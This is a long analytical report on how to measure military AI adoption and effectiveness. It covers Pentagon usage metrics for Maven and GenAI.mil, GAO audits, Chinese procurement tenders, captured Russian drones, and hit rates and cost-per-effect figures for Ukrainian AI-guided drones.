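Some of the best evidence that headquarters depend on Maven is that they have given up other systems. Stanley says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A headquarters that has closed its old software can't easily carry on without Maven, so this comes close to the test of integration in the claims office. The evidence would be much stronger if Stanley had named the systems and the units that gave them up.

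The Pentagon did something similar on a smaller scale with GAMECHANGER, a search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents. The CDAO closed it on 26 June 2026 and sent its users to a trial version in GenAI.mil, with the full version due later in the summer. People who need to look up a policy now depend on GenAI.mil, whether or not it works better than the old tool.

The evidence that staffing has changed is weaker. The Marine Corps told commands to name a lead officer to put Maven into use, but that officer may have another full-time job. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training on GenAI.mil, about one for every 30 who had used it, and more were on a waiting list. In exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps has used Maven to run a targeting team of about 20 people, but exercises don't change a unit's permanent staffing.

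Job cuts can't substitute for this evidence. The Pentagon shed 78,000 civilian employees in 2025 and has no plans to assess the effects, according to Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026). GenAI.mil launched only in December 2025, so it can't explain many of the departures.

Supply work illustrates the difference between deployment and integration. In September, Stanley said that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Later that month, Stanley said the Pentagon was "not good at" connecting its supply chains, from the factory to the front, in a way that would prepare it for a long war. Both statements can be true, because a supply depot may have Maven accounts and still order spare parts using the old planning tables.

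### The measures in the January 2026 strategy

Hegseth set out an AI strategy in a memo on 9 January and ordered officials to measure its progress (Department of War, 2026). The last column of this table lists ways that results on each measure could improve without the armed forces fighting any better.

| Measure | What it covers | How to improve it without fighting better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment speed | Deployment | Release unfinished software |
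| Operational cycle time | A possible effect, depending on the definition | Skip checks |
| Use of AI systems | Use | Order staff to log in, or run agents on trivial jobs |
| Effect on missions | Effects | Compare the system with an unusually bad year |
| New models within 30 days of public release | Deployment | Switch models before testing them properly |

Mission impact is the measure an analyst would most like to see. Hegseth left the CDAO to define both mission impact and usage. Future funding and decisions about which AI capabilities to drop are to depend "principally" on these two measures.

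There is a good argument for tying AI programmes' funding to their usage and mission impact, since this could end programmes that nobody uses. But usage is easy to count and mission impact is hard to measure, so usage may decide most cases. If one tool helps 10,000 clerks write letters and another helps 40 analysts find sea mines, the letter-writing tool ranks higher on usage alone, with 250 times as many users. Managers who need users to keep their funding will also recruit them, and a rise in usage will then be weaker evidence that staff find a tool valuable.

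Hegseth also ordered a funding review of exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate" AI. This gives commanders a reason to include AI whether or not it helps, so the number of exercises with AI is now a weak measure of demand for it. Worse for measurement, it also gives them a reason to stop holding exercises without AI, which are the natural baseline for exercises with it.

The 30-day target is the easiest to check from outside. In February 2026 the Pentagon announced that OpenAI would join GenAI.mil (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*). In June, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported a launch date that later slipped. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok arrived on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *The US military gets its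 own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the launch. The Next Web had reported in mid-June that both were already on the platform, which shows how easily an announcement can be mistaken for deployment.

The delay of more than six months doesn't prove that the Pentagon is missing its target. The 30 days run from a model's public release, not from the announcement of a partnership, and a new supplier has to pass security tests that an update to an approved model might not need. The Pentagon could make a fair check possible by publishing the date each new model became available to its staff.

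### What auditors could find out

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has had trouble establishing what AI the Pentagon has. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the department's inventory of AI activities left out classified work. Most federal agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI uses, but the Pentagon doesn't have to, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Its officials showed the auditors a classified list of over 200 AI-related activities. The department also says its staff have created more than 100,000 agents, so a total of military "AI uses" means little without a rule for what counts as one. The auditors also found that the Pentagon wasn't systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, which makes it more likely to repeat its mistakes.

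The Pentagon can't fully identify its AI workforce or the jobs that require AI skills, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It planned to label these jobs in its personnel databases by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish. Until it does, nobody can count how many posts it has created or changed because of AI, which makes it much harder to test Ding's theory about engineers or Horowitz's about organisations.

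The auditors had also asked for performance indicators for AI. They marked that recommendation as implemented after the Pentagon issued a strategy in 2023 and guidance in 2024 on how to develop and review such indicators. The Pentagon met the recommendation by setting up a process for measuring and didn't have to publish any measurements, so the "implemented" status isn't evidence of good results.

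Tracking has been worse for joint command and control, the effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. Maven now has a central part in that effort. In 2025 GAO warned that without a common framework any progress would "remain hard to understand", as Olson (2025) reported. GAO still lists its recommendation to create that framework as open.

The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) mentions a February 2026 evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, integrated Maven. That evaluation may come much closer to answering the question of integration, but it is classified.

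### Allies and dependence on one supplier

There is much less public evidence about America's allies. CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's users but gives no figures for their accounts, tokens or spending, so an analyst can't rate the evidence of their adoption above the weakest kind in the table. An ally that adopts Maven also depends on an American company, just as a Chinese firm that rents chips abroad depends on the chips' owner.

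The Pentagon found it had a similar problem in 2026. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks, and Maven has used its Claude models for language functions. During contract talks, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, which requires defence contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic is challenging the designation in court.

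Michael admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and couldn't simply turn on another model, because connecting one to a classified system takes a lot of work. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI suppliers, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, but CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, would become available in Maven.

Nobody could have predicted this from the figures for users or tokens. A force with 100,000 users but only one approved language model can lose some of its tools in a contract dispute, although Maven's map and image recognition don't depend on Claude in the same way. The difficulty of replacing Claude is weak evidence that Maven's users had come to rely on it, because security approval would have taken time even if few people used the model. The useful figures would be the number of approved models on each classified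 network and the number of days needed to replace one.

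## Estimating military AI adoption where little is published

The Pentagon publishes unreliable user counts, but China and Russia publish nothing comparable for their own forces. Outsiders have to estimate adoption from the evidence that armed forces leave when they buy, train, recruit and fight.

| Trace | What it bears on | How it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tender (a published request for bids) | A capability the force wants | The force may buy nothing, or something that fails |
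| Contract award | Capability, or deployment if the product already exists | Signing a contract doesn't prove delivery or use |
| Exercise | Capability and deployment | Organisers script events and choose what to film |
| Doctrine and military journals | Integration, if units have to follow them | Writers describe the force they would like to have |
| Job notice | Integration | The post may stay empty |
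| Satellite image | Deployment of equipment | It doesn't reveal the software inside |
| Captured equipment | Capability and deployment | It may not be typical, and captors choose what to publish |

None of these traces can establish an effect by itself, and job notices can even suggest the opposite of what is happening. China's military has to compete for science and engineering graduates with civilian employers that pay more, as the US Army once did for electricians, so a notice that keeps reappearing may mean that nobody suitable applied.

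Sightings of equipment can suggest that it is in use without revealing how much of its work AI does. In December 2024, for example, observers saw a large Chinese drone, the WZ-9, flying occasionally from a base in the South China Sea, and the Pentagon reasonably inferred that it was "semi-operational".

### What Chinese military tenders ask for

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish some of their purchase requests to attract companies that haven't worked for them before. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 of these requests from 2023 and 2024.

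The researchers used keywords and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to pick out the AI-related requests from a larger set of procurement documents. The same model translated the requests and extracted the main details, and the researchers checked some of its output. They then read a large share of the requests themselves, looking for projects in command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

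The figure of 9,000 overstates the number of AI systems the PLA wanted. It includes hardware that might run AI and projects that only collect data. One request for a security system listed more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. In space and cyber projects it was often unclear whether an "algorithm" involved AI, and the researchers usually included such projects. They sensibly didn't count requests by purpose. The collection also leaves out classified tenders and major weapons, so it probably has too many experiments and too few mature programmes.

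The requests were specific. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a library of material for making deepfakes (fabricated video and audio), drawing on sources in at least ten languages. Many concerned finding submarines, including the preparatory work of mapping ocean noise, salinity and temperature. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and only a few were for assessing damage after a strike.

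Budgets in the Chinese requests were mostly small, and many requests set a deadline of three to six months. ChatGPT took longer than that to get from a Pentagon announcement to GenAI.mil, but the two periods aren't directly comparable because Chinese suppliers may miss their deadlines or deliver something that works only in a demonstration. Many requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes the youngest AI companies.

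A request can't show that a system works, because the PLA publishes it before anyone has delivered anything. Probasco and colleagues had no information on how the products performed or whether units adopted them. If anything, a request is evidence of what a force lacks. The documents have also disappeared from the web since the researchers collected them, so if analysts find fewer requests for 2027, the PLA may have become more secretive.

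### From requests to contracts and headlines

Contract awards are better evidence, because a supplier has at least won the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years, with 1,560 winning organisations. One purchase can produce several documents, from a statement of intent to a formal tender, so these awards may not match the 9,000 requests in the other collection one-to-one. The ratio between the two totals, about a third, is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of requests that led to a contract.

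Winners averaged fewer than two notices each, which fits a force trying out many suppliers. Repeat contracts for the same product would be much stronger evidence of integration, because a unit that depends on a product would normally pay for maintenance, training and more copies.

Some analyses of these records claim more than their evidence supports. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* cites the award notices in describing a "whole-of-nation diffusion model" that carries commercial technology into the armed forces at scale. The notices show many routes for that technology to enter the armed forces, but not the scale. *China’s AI Arsenal* (2026), an article that draws on CSET's procurement research, claims that "the PLA is delivering", but its example is drone swarms that the PLA is still developing.

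In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models. One news story about it was headlined *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), but the procurement records the story describes show only that the PLA sought servers able to run the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. The committees' chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and critical infrastructure, so they have a reason to stress military links.

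Their report does contain more worrying evidence about capability from September, when an American developer found that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone, including the PLA, can download Zhipu's model. A small cyber unit could use it without the years of reorganisation that a whole army needs, so capability may be a better guide to what the PLA can do in cyber operations than in other fields.

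### Obstacles inside the Chinese military

In *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) argue that China's impressive equipment doesn't translate directly into effectiveness. They interviewed military operators from the United States, Taiwan, India and other countries who had dealt with the PLA firsthand. They looked for weaknesses to correct for studies that focus on China's strengths, so their findings are not a balanced assessment.

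Corruption may be the most serious obstacle to the Chinese military's use of AI. Jones and colleagues list fake maintenance records and falsified training certificates and proficiency reports. Even a good model will forecast demand for spare parts incorrectly if the maintenance records it uses are fake. False test reports would also let bad systems into service. Even China's leaders may not know how well their units use AI, so a leaked official figure might be wrong.

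Command is another difficulty for the PLA. Its units have both a military commander and a political commissar, which could slow decisions in combat, and recent purges have removed many senior officers. According to *China's AI Arsenal*, China's leaders don't trust the chain of command and hope AI will make up for inexperienced officers. That gives them a strong motive to deploy decision-support systems. But to integrate these systems, they must also let officers act on or reject the recommendations, and they may be unwilling to give that authority to officers they distrust.

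Jones and colleagues also expect the PLA to struggle with targets it hasn't planned for, and dealing with such targets is much of what Maven is for. This is consistent with the tenders, in which the PLA asks for help finding and tracking targets. Because the two kinds of evidence come from different sources, their agreement makes the conclusion somewhat more credible.

China's shortage of military data is harder to judge. Systems that recognise weapons need material such as classified images and radar signatures, and a force with little combat experience has less of it. *US advisory body says China's data dominance gives it AI advantage* (Chen, 2026) reports the opposite concern, that China's drive to treat data as a national asset could put it ahead. Both could be true, since commercial data won't train a model to recognise the sound of an American submarine. The requests for ocean data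 suggest that the PLA is trying to fill the gap itself.

Chinese experts admit to problems too. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* collects their views from 59 journal articles published between 2020 and 2022. Experts who criticise their own side are usually more believable than those who praise it, although researchers who want funding have a reason to describe unsolved problems. The articles are also too old to provide much evidence about language models.

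### The latest official US assessment

The Pentagon's most recent full assessment is the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025*, released in December 2025. It describes China's defence industry as developing AI and delivering it to the PLA, but calls the AI features shown at the 2024 Zhuhai air show either "aspirational" or "modest". Drones sold as intelligent generally still needed people to fly them remotely, program fixed targets beforehand or give them extensive instructions.

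That judgement deserves some weight, because a defence department asking for money usually gains from making its rival look strong. But the preface also stresses President Trump's wish for better relations with Beijing, so the incentives are mixed. A bigger problem is that most of the evidence is from 2024.

The Pentagon says that links with civilian companies give the PLA "an opportunity to incorporate" recent advances in AI, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). That wording does not show that the PLA has deployed them.

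Two assessments from 2026 cover the PLA as a whole, not AI specifically. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, finds both disruption and progress, with purges continuing while the force moves towards its 2027 goals for Taiwan. The Washington Times (2026) reported that General Adams, a US intelligence chief, said in April 2026 that Chinese leaders were still unsure whether their forces were ready to take the island.

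### Russia's drones and what captured ones reveal

Russia also keeps its military programmes secret, but its drones come down in Ukraine, where engineers can take them apart. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) combines technical findings from captured drones with Russian policy documents, interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, and posts from more than 150 Telegram channels. Some of these channels are run by the engineers and volunteers who build the drones.

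The V2U attack drone shows how much more an analyst can learn this way. Ukrainian specialists found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control it. That rules out a remote pilot, but the drone might still have flown to coordinates set before launch. They also found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects in a camera image. On the battlefield, V2Us appeared to choose their own targets and coordinate in groups using visual markings. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

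This is good evidence of capability and deployment, because the drone's parts and behaviour support each other. It isn't evidence that the V2U is effective, and Russia has kept using it despite civilian casualties. A few wrecks also can't show what share of Russia's drones work this way, and the drones Ukraine brings down may differ from those that get through.

Analysts can also check official claims against captured parts. Russia wants technological independence, but of 705 AI-related components recovered from its drones, American companies supplied 69% of the memory, 57% of the processors and 38% of the sensors. Chinese companies supplied less than 9% of all the components. These shares are based on where each company is headquartered, so they don't show where the parts were made or who sold them to Russia.

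The best evidence of integration comes from training. Private drone schools quickly add new models to their courses, let students test them at length, and pass the results back to engineers. The state often gets involved late. Civilian engineers and volunteers started the Molniya drone, for example, and the government paid for mass production once the design had proved effective at the front.

Russia's national AI statistics would have been little help in predicting its military use of AI. Under its strategy, Russia plans to expand computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030. If Russia counts 16-bit operations, as China does, the target equals about 1,000 H100s, and a single Chinese data centre, at Horinger, has about 80 times as much. But national compute is a poor guide to narrow military uses of AI, because Russian developers adapt foreign models that anyone can download,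 and a drone needs only a small onboard computer.

### Does China combine Western technology with Russian speed?

*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article published by the US Army War College, describes three approaches to buying military AI and argues that China's approach combines the strengths of the other two while avoiding their weaknesses.

| | Western | Russian | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
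| Where projects start | Formal requirements | Often volunteers and small workshops | State-owned firms, and tenders open to commercial ones |
| Speed | Five to ten years for a typical programme | Weeks to modify a drone | Three to six months demanded for many small projects |
| Main test | Trials and certification | Combat | Trials and exercises |
| Main weakness | Few, expensive systems that change slowly | Unreliable systems and little oversight | Possibly false test results |
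| Best outside evidence | Budgets and audits | Captured equipment | Tenders and awards |

The speeds in the table aren't comparable because the Western figure covers a whole programme from concept to deployment, while the Russian one covers changes to a weapon already in use. Western software can also change quickly, and Ruzic notes that German contractors send updates straight to the front in Ukraine.

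Ruzic admits that the Chinese model is "deductive", meaning it comes from outward signs rather than from documents on how the PLA works. These include military exercises, official references to cooperation with civilian firms, and two articles in the PLA's newspaper on "dissipative warfare", the idea of overwhelming an enemy by acting faster than its procedures allow it to respond. Ruzic treats the articles as doctrine, but units don't have to change how they fight because of a newspaper article.

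The exercises are also weak evidence. As an example of what "2024" exercises demonstrated, Ruzic cites a display by a group of uncrewed boats, but the article dates that display to March 2026. The Pentagon says China used official and fake online accounts to exaggerate the PLA's abilities around the 2024 exercises near Taiwan.

A better test is to look for evidence that would be unlikely if Ruzic were wrong. China would publish tenders, hold displays and praise civilian technology whether or not its efforts were succeeding. But its military units would be likely to send complaints to engineers and get a working change back within weeks only if those efforts were succeeding, and there is no public evidence that this happens.

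The claim about technology has more support, because China has strong commercial AI companies and the PLA clearly wants their products. But Ruzic credits China with access to cutting-edge chipmaking, while the Department of War found that limited access to advanced AI chips was holding China back in 2024. The claim about speed is mostly speculation. Russia is fast because it is fighting a war in which failures have consequences within days, and the PLA is not. False test reports would also deprive the PLA of reliable feedback from testing, which is the next best source. The more modest conclusion, that China is trying to combine technology and speed, is probably right.

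### How to state confidence when evidence is thin

An analyst can make a judgement like this easier to check by working through five steps.

1. Write the claim narrowly, with one force, one use, one of the five steps and a date. "The PLA uses AI" would be true if a single clerk did.
2. Trace each report back to its original evidence, and count that evidence once.
3. Ask who gains from exaggeration and who gains from concealment. Beijing may want to frighten Taiwan and also to hide its best systems. American officials may want bigger budgets, and Ukraine may want more help from its allies. Give more weight to evidence that hurts the side providing it.
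4. Estimate how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.
5. Give a probability, say separately how firm it is, and name the evidence that would change it.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% probability that a certain PLA headquarters uses AI to choose targets, which is odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. A tender for such a system then turns up. The analyst thinks there was a 90% chance of seeing one if the headquarters uses the system and a 60% chance if it doesn't, since forces request many things they never adopt:

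0.43 × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.64, or a probability of 39%

If a think tank and a newspaper repeat the story, an analyst who treats each as new evidence will wrongly raise the probability to 59%. A repeat contract for maintenance and training would justify a bigger change. If the chance of seeing one is 50% when the system is in use and 10% when it isn't, seeing one raises the odds fivefold and the probability from 39% to 76%. All these inputs are guesses, but writing them down lets others dispute them.

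The wording of a claim should match the step that the evidence reaches. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025) does this well when it says that the PLA has "demonstrated interest" in generative AI for military intelligence, has designed systems that use it, and has "likely procured" it. The table applies the procedure to the evidence on China and Russia. Its probabilities are rough judgements, and "low" confidence means one good document could change the figure a lot.

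| Claim about late 2026 | Probability | Confidence | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The PLA is testing AI for many military purposes | Over 95% | High | Proof that most of the tenders and awards were fake |
| At least one PLA unit uses a language model in its regular work | About 90% | Moderate | Records showing that suppliers failed to deliver |
| Most PLA combat headquarters depend on AI to find targets | About 10% | Low | Repeat contracts, or the closure of older systems |
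| Russia has used a drone that selects targets without an operator | About 85% | Moderate | An independent examination of the V2U's software |

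## Testing whether AI improves military performance

A force can use AI every day without fighting any better. People often cite two claims that AI does improve results. One is that an American headquarters used AI to do the work of 2,000 people with 20, and the other is that Ukrainian drones hit their targets several times as often when AI steers them.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practise the whole process of striking a target, from finding and identifying it to checking that it is lawful, assigning it to a unit and firing. They start with simulations and finish by firing live rounds at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq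 war, which is widely considered the most efficient in American military history. The corps used about 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000.

That would be a hundredfold saving in labour, but Probasco doesn't say which measure of performance the two cells matched on, or in what scenario. The evidence comes from one development exercise that the researchers attended and from interviews with soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors, most of whom had worked on the system. Probasco set out to explain how they built it, and nobody seems to have run the two methods side by side.

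The 2003 cell and the corps had only their general job in common, picking out and striking targets before they moved or disappeared. The cell faced a real enemy, while the corps fired at practice targets. The corps also had easy access to satellite images, which army artillery staffs otherwise lack, and software that passed each request from analyst to commander to firing unit. The access and the software could have saved a lot of labour even with the image recognition turned off. Soldiers did turn some algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling.

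The headcount is uncertain too. At least 21 companies worked on the system, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises, but Probasco doesn't say whether the 20 include those engineers. Developers also updated the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so the team had far more practice with its tools than most headquarters would.

The comparison is decent evidence that a small team with modern software can run a process that used to need a much larger team. It is weak evidence of how much AI contributed to the reduction in staff, and even weaker evidence of how the team would perform against an enemy that uses decoys and cuts the team's connections.

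Army leaders now hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If 20 people each decided alone, they would have:

20 × 60 minutes ÷ 1,000 = 1.2 minutes per decision

A team could reach that speed by approving whatever the software highlights, so the number of decisions means nothing without the number of mistakes.

### Drones that steer themselves at the end

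Ukraine offers evidence from combat. Its most common attack weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small explosive quadcopter whose pilot wears goggles showing the view from its camera. Pilots often lose the radio link just before impact, because Russian jammers protect the target or hills and buildings block the signal. With AI guidance, the pilot still finds the target but then flips a switch, and software on the drone tracks the target in the camera image and steers the last few hundred metres by itself.

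CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, reports that AI guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. The evidence for these figures is agreement among interviewees from several military organisations and companies, not flight logs, and some of those companies make the guidance modules. The definition of a "hit" is also fairly generous, since the drone only has to strike within a reasonable radius of the target, which may not disable a tank.

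Taking the middle of each range, the number of drones needed per hit is:

without AI: 1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7

with AI: 1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.3

The difference is bigger for a commander who needs to be fairly sure of a hit. If each drone's chances don't depend on the others', a 90% chance of at least one hit takes 15 ordinary drones but only two guided ones.

A whole fleet improves much less than a single drone, because most drones may not have the module. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024 out of nearly 2 million, or 0.5%. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* reported an estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, and called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". The average hit rates would be:

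0.5% guided: 0.005 × 75% + 0.995 × 15% ≈ 15%

50% guided: 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 15% = 45%

Guiding half the fleet gives a threefold gain. Even a fully guided fleet would gain only fivefold, and a twelvefold gain would need a hit rate of 180%. Breaking Defense's own figure is that guidance makes a drone three or four times as likely to hit, which would give the half-guided fleet a gain of only 2 to 2.5 times.

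Total hits could still rise twelvefold if Ukraine also launched four times as many drones. A fourfold increase in launches is plausible, since StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* puts Ukrainian production at 1.5 million drones in 2024 and about 5 million in 2025, with at least 8 million planned for 2026. But most of the increase in hits would then come from producing more drones rather than from AI.

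### The baseline for a human pilot

The size of all these gains depends on how often drones hit without AI, and estimates of that vary a lot. CSIS puts the success rate of highly skilled pilots at 30% to 50%. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that a Ukrainian official gave Reuters the same range in 2024 for manual drones in general.

The best record comes from one Ukrainian drone team, for which Jajcay kept statistics during six months as a volunteer (*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, 2025). In 43% of the sorties the team flew, the drone hit its intended target and exploded. The rate falls to between 20% and 30% if it includes missions that commanders requested but the team had to refuse, for example because of weather or jamming.

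| | If manual drones hit 15% | If manual drones hit 43% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual drones per hit | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Guided drones per hit | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Fleet average with half guided | 45% | 59% |
| Gain over a fleet with 0.5% guided | 2.9 times | 1.4 times |

Jajcay's log also helps to check whether 75% is believable. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of the team's sorties. If guidance made jamming harmless and those drones then did as well as the rest, the hit rate would be:

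43 ÷ (100 − 31) ≈ 62%

To reach 75%, guidance would also have to make up for many of the pilots' errors or losses of signal near the ground. This is plausible, since the software is meant to help with both. But it can't help when the drone reaches its target and the warhead fails to explode, which happened in about 10% of the team's sorties. CSIS's interviewees may have counted such cases as hits.

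How commanders allocated guided drones could bias the comparison in either direction. While the drones were scarce, commanders may have given them to their best crews, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI, or sent them where jamming was worst, which would hide some of it.

The gain from AI guidance should be largest for inexperienced drone pilots. Soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less, while Ukraine's basic course for drone pilots takes about five weeks and its graduates still need practice. For a country short of trained people, turning an average soldier into a passable pilot may be worth more than making an expert slightly better.

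### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Three months after CSIS published its figures, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither side was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested them for almost two years called the technology "raw". Quadcopters struggled to get close enough to a target, lost track of moving ones, and couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres. CSIS had reported that drones locked on at an average of 1 kilometre in combat. The two reports could both be right if they describe different products, but a buyer would want to know which product is typical.

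The objection about scale is out of date, because Ukraine now uses AI-guided drones in large numbers. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance spread widely among short-range drones in 2025. In spring 2026 it spread among "middle-strike" drones, fixed-wing aircraft that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of one such model, the Hornet, in three months, mostly with AI guidance. Ukraine bought about the same number of AI-enhanced drones in all of 2024.

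The objection about reliability is harder to dismiss, because neither article gives a hit rate. The manufacturer quoted in 2025 said that guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones but was a problem on quadcopters, and the middle-strike campaign is consistent with that. AI-assisted interception of Russian attack drones is also at an early stage. Varenikova (2026) reported dozens of such interceptions between November 2025 and June 2026.

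National totals don't give a hit rate either, because a rate also needs the number of launches. Ukraine claimed 819,737 drone strikes in 2025, or about 68,000 a month, according to Army Technology (2026). StrategyPage's *Record Ukrainian Drone Attacks In June* (2026) reports more than 200,000 targets hit in June 2026, about three times as many, while planned drone production for 2026 is only 1.6 times that of 2025. If the two counts used the same rules, hits per drone built rose by about 80%. AI could explain that increase, but so could better pilots or more Russian troops in the open. Ukrainian units also earn points for kills, which gives them a reason to claim doubtful ones.

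Both armies also avoid jamming without AI by flying drones on a long fibre-optic cable. No jammer can block the cable, but it can snag and roughly doubles the price of a drone. An army choosing what to buy should therefore compare AI-guided drones with fibre-optic drones as well as with ordinary radio-controlled ones.

Drones that overcome jamming still have to contend with the inflatable tanks and dummy guns that both sides set out to fool cameras. CSIS found that developers have to keep retraining their models to cope. A hit rate from 2025 may no longer hold in 2026, even for the same drone.

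### Russia's 77.7%

Russia's best-known figure is for the Lancet, a loitering munition (an explosive drone that can circle while its crew looks for a target). Ruzic repeats a Russian claim that 77.7% of Lancets hit a target. According to www1.ru's *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases* (2025), the number comes from LostArmour, which Shephard Media's *Russia reaches new monthly record for Lancet use in Ukraine* describes as a pro-Russian website.

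Army Recognition's *Russia Launches Over 2800 Lancet Drones Targeting Ukrainian Artillery* reports that 2,182 of 2,806 launches hit their targets. Only 738 hits, or 26% of all launches, destroyed the target, and the other 1,444 damaged it. Another 417 launches had no confirmed result.

An outside website can count only the launches that leave public evidence, which for the Lancet is mostly video. Oryx's *Hit or Miss* (2022) notes that Russian uploads include some misses and some strikes on obvious decoys, so the uploaders don't hide every failure. But if they had left out 1,000 misses, the true hit rate would be 57%. Video is also a poor guide to damage. A Ukrainian officer quoted in Forbes' *Spiking The Guns* (2024) had seen his own gun "destroyed" online several times while it remained in service.

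Britain's defence ministry judged the Lancet drone one of Russia's most effective new weapons, according to Forces News' *One-way-attack drones become a 'step change' for Russia's military effectiveness*. The same report describes a human pilot steering it to the target by live video, so even an accurate hit rate would mostly reflect good pilots and a better aircraft. Russia also tried automatic lock-on. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Breaking Defense reports that Russia apparently abandoned the feature.

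### Cost per effect

A weapon that hits more often can still be a bad purchase. Ruzic proposes judging AI weapons by *cost per effect*:

cost per effect = total cost of the programme ÷ confirmed effects

In Ruzic's example, a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 loitering munition that destroys one costs $30,000, ten times less. This assumes that every loitering munition destroys something. With LostArmour's own count for the Lancet, the cost would be:

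$30,000 ÷ 0.26 ≈ $115,000

The advantage shrinks from 10 times to 2.6, before adding the cost of crews and of the reconnaissance drones that find the targets.

For FPV drones the measure favours AI. Jajcay puts the materials for one sortie at about $500, and CSIS reports that a guidance module costs $50 to $100:

without AI, hitting 15%: $500 ÷ 0.15 ≈ $3,300 per hit

without AI, hitting 43%: $500 ÷ 0.43 ≈ $1,160 per hit

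with AI, hitting 75%: $600 ÷ 0.75 = $800 per hit

The module pays for itself even when the comparison is with Jajcay's relatively successful team. Jajcay prefers mortars, whose shells cost less than $100 each, but that is the cost per shot, and mortars also miss. At $100 a shell, they are cheaper than a guided drone only if they need fewer than eight shells per hit.

Deciding what counts as an effect is harder. Most of the team's sorties were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already struck. Fewer than 10% did something only an FPV drone could do. If the share was 5%, each of those strikes cost $10,000. Guidance that raises the hit rate on targets already out of action would barely help the army, even though it improves the statistics.

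### Time to adapt

Because the enemy responds, Ruzic also wants armies to measure how long they take to adapt to a countermeasure. The clock could start when a new jammer or decoy cuts the hit rate and stop when the rate recovers. Suppose a new countermeasure appears every 26 weeks and cuts a drone's hit rate from 75% to 30% until engineers find an answer. The average rate over the 26 weeks would be:

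answer in 4 weeks: (4 × 30% + 22 × 75%) ÷ 26 ≈ 68%

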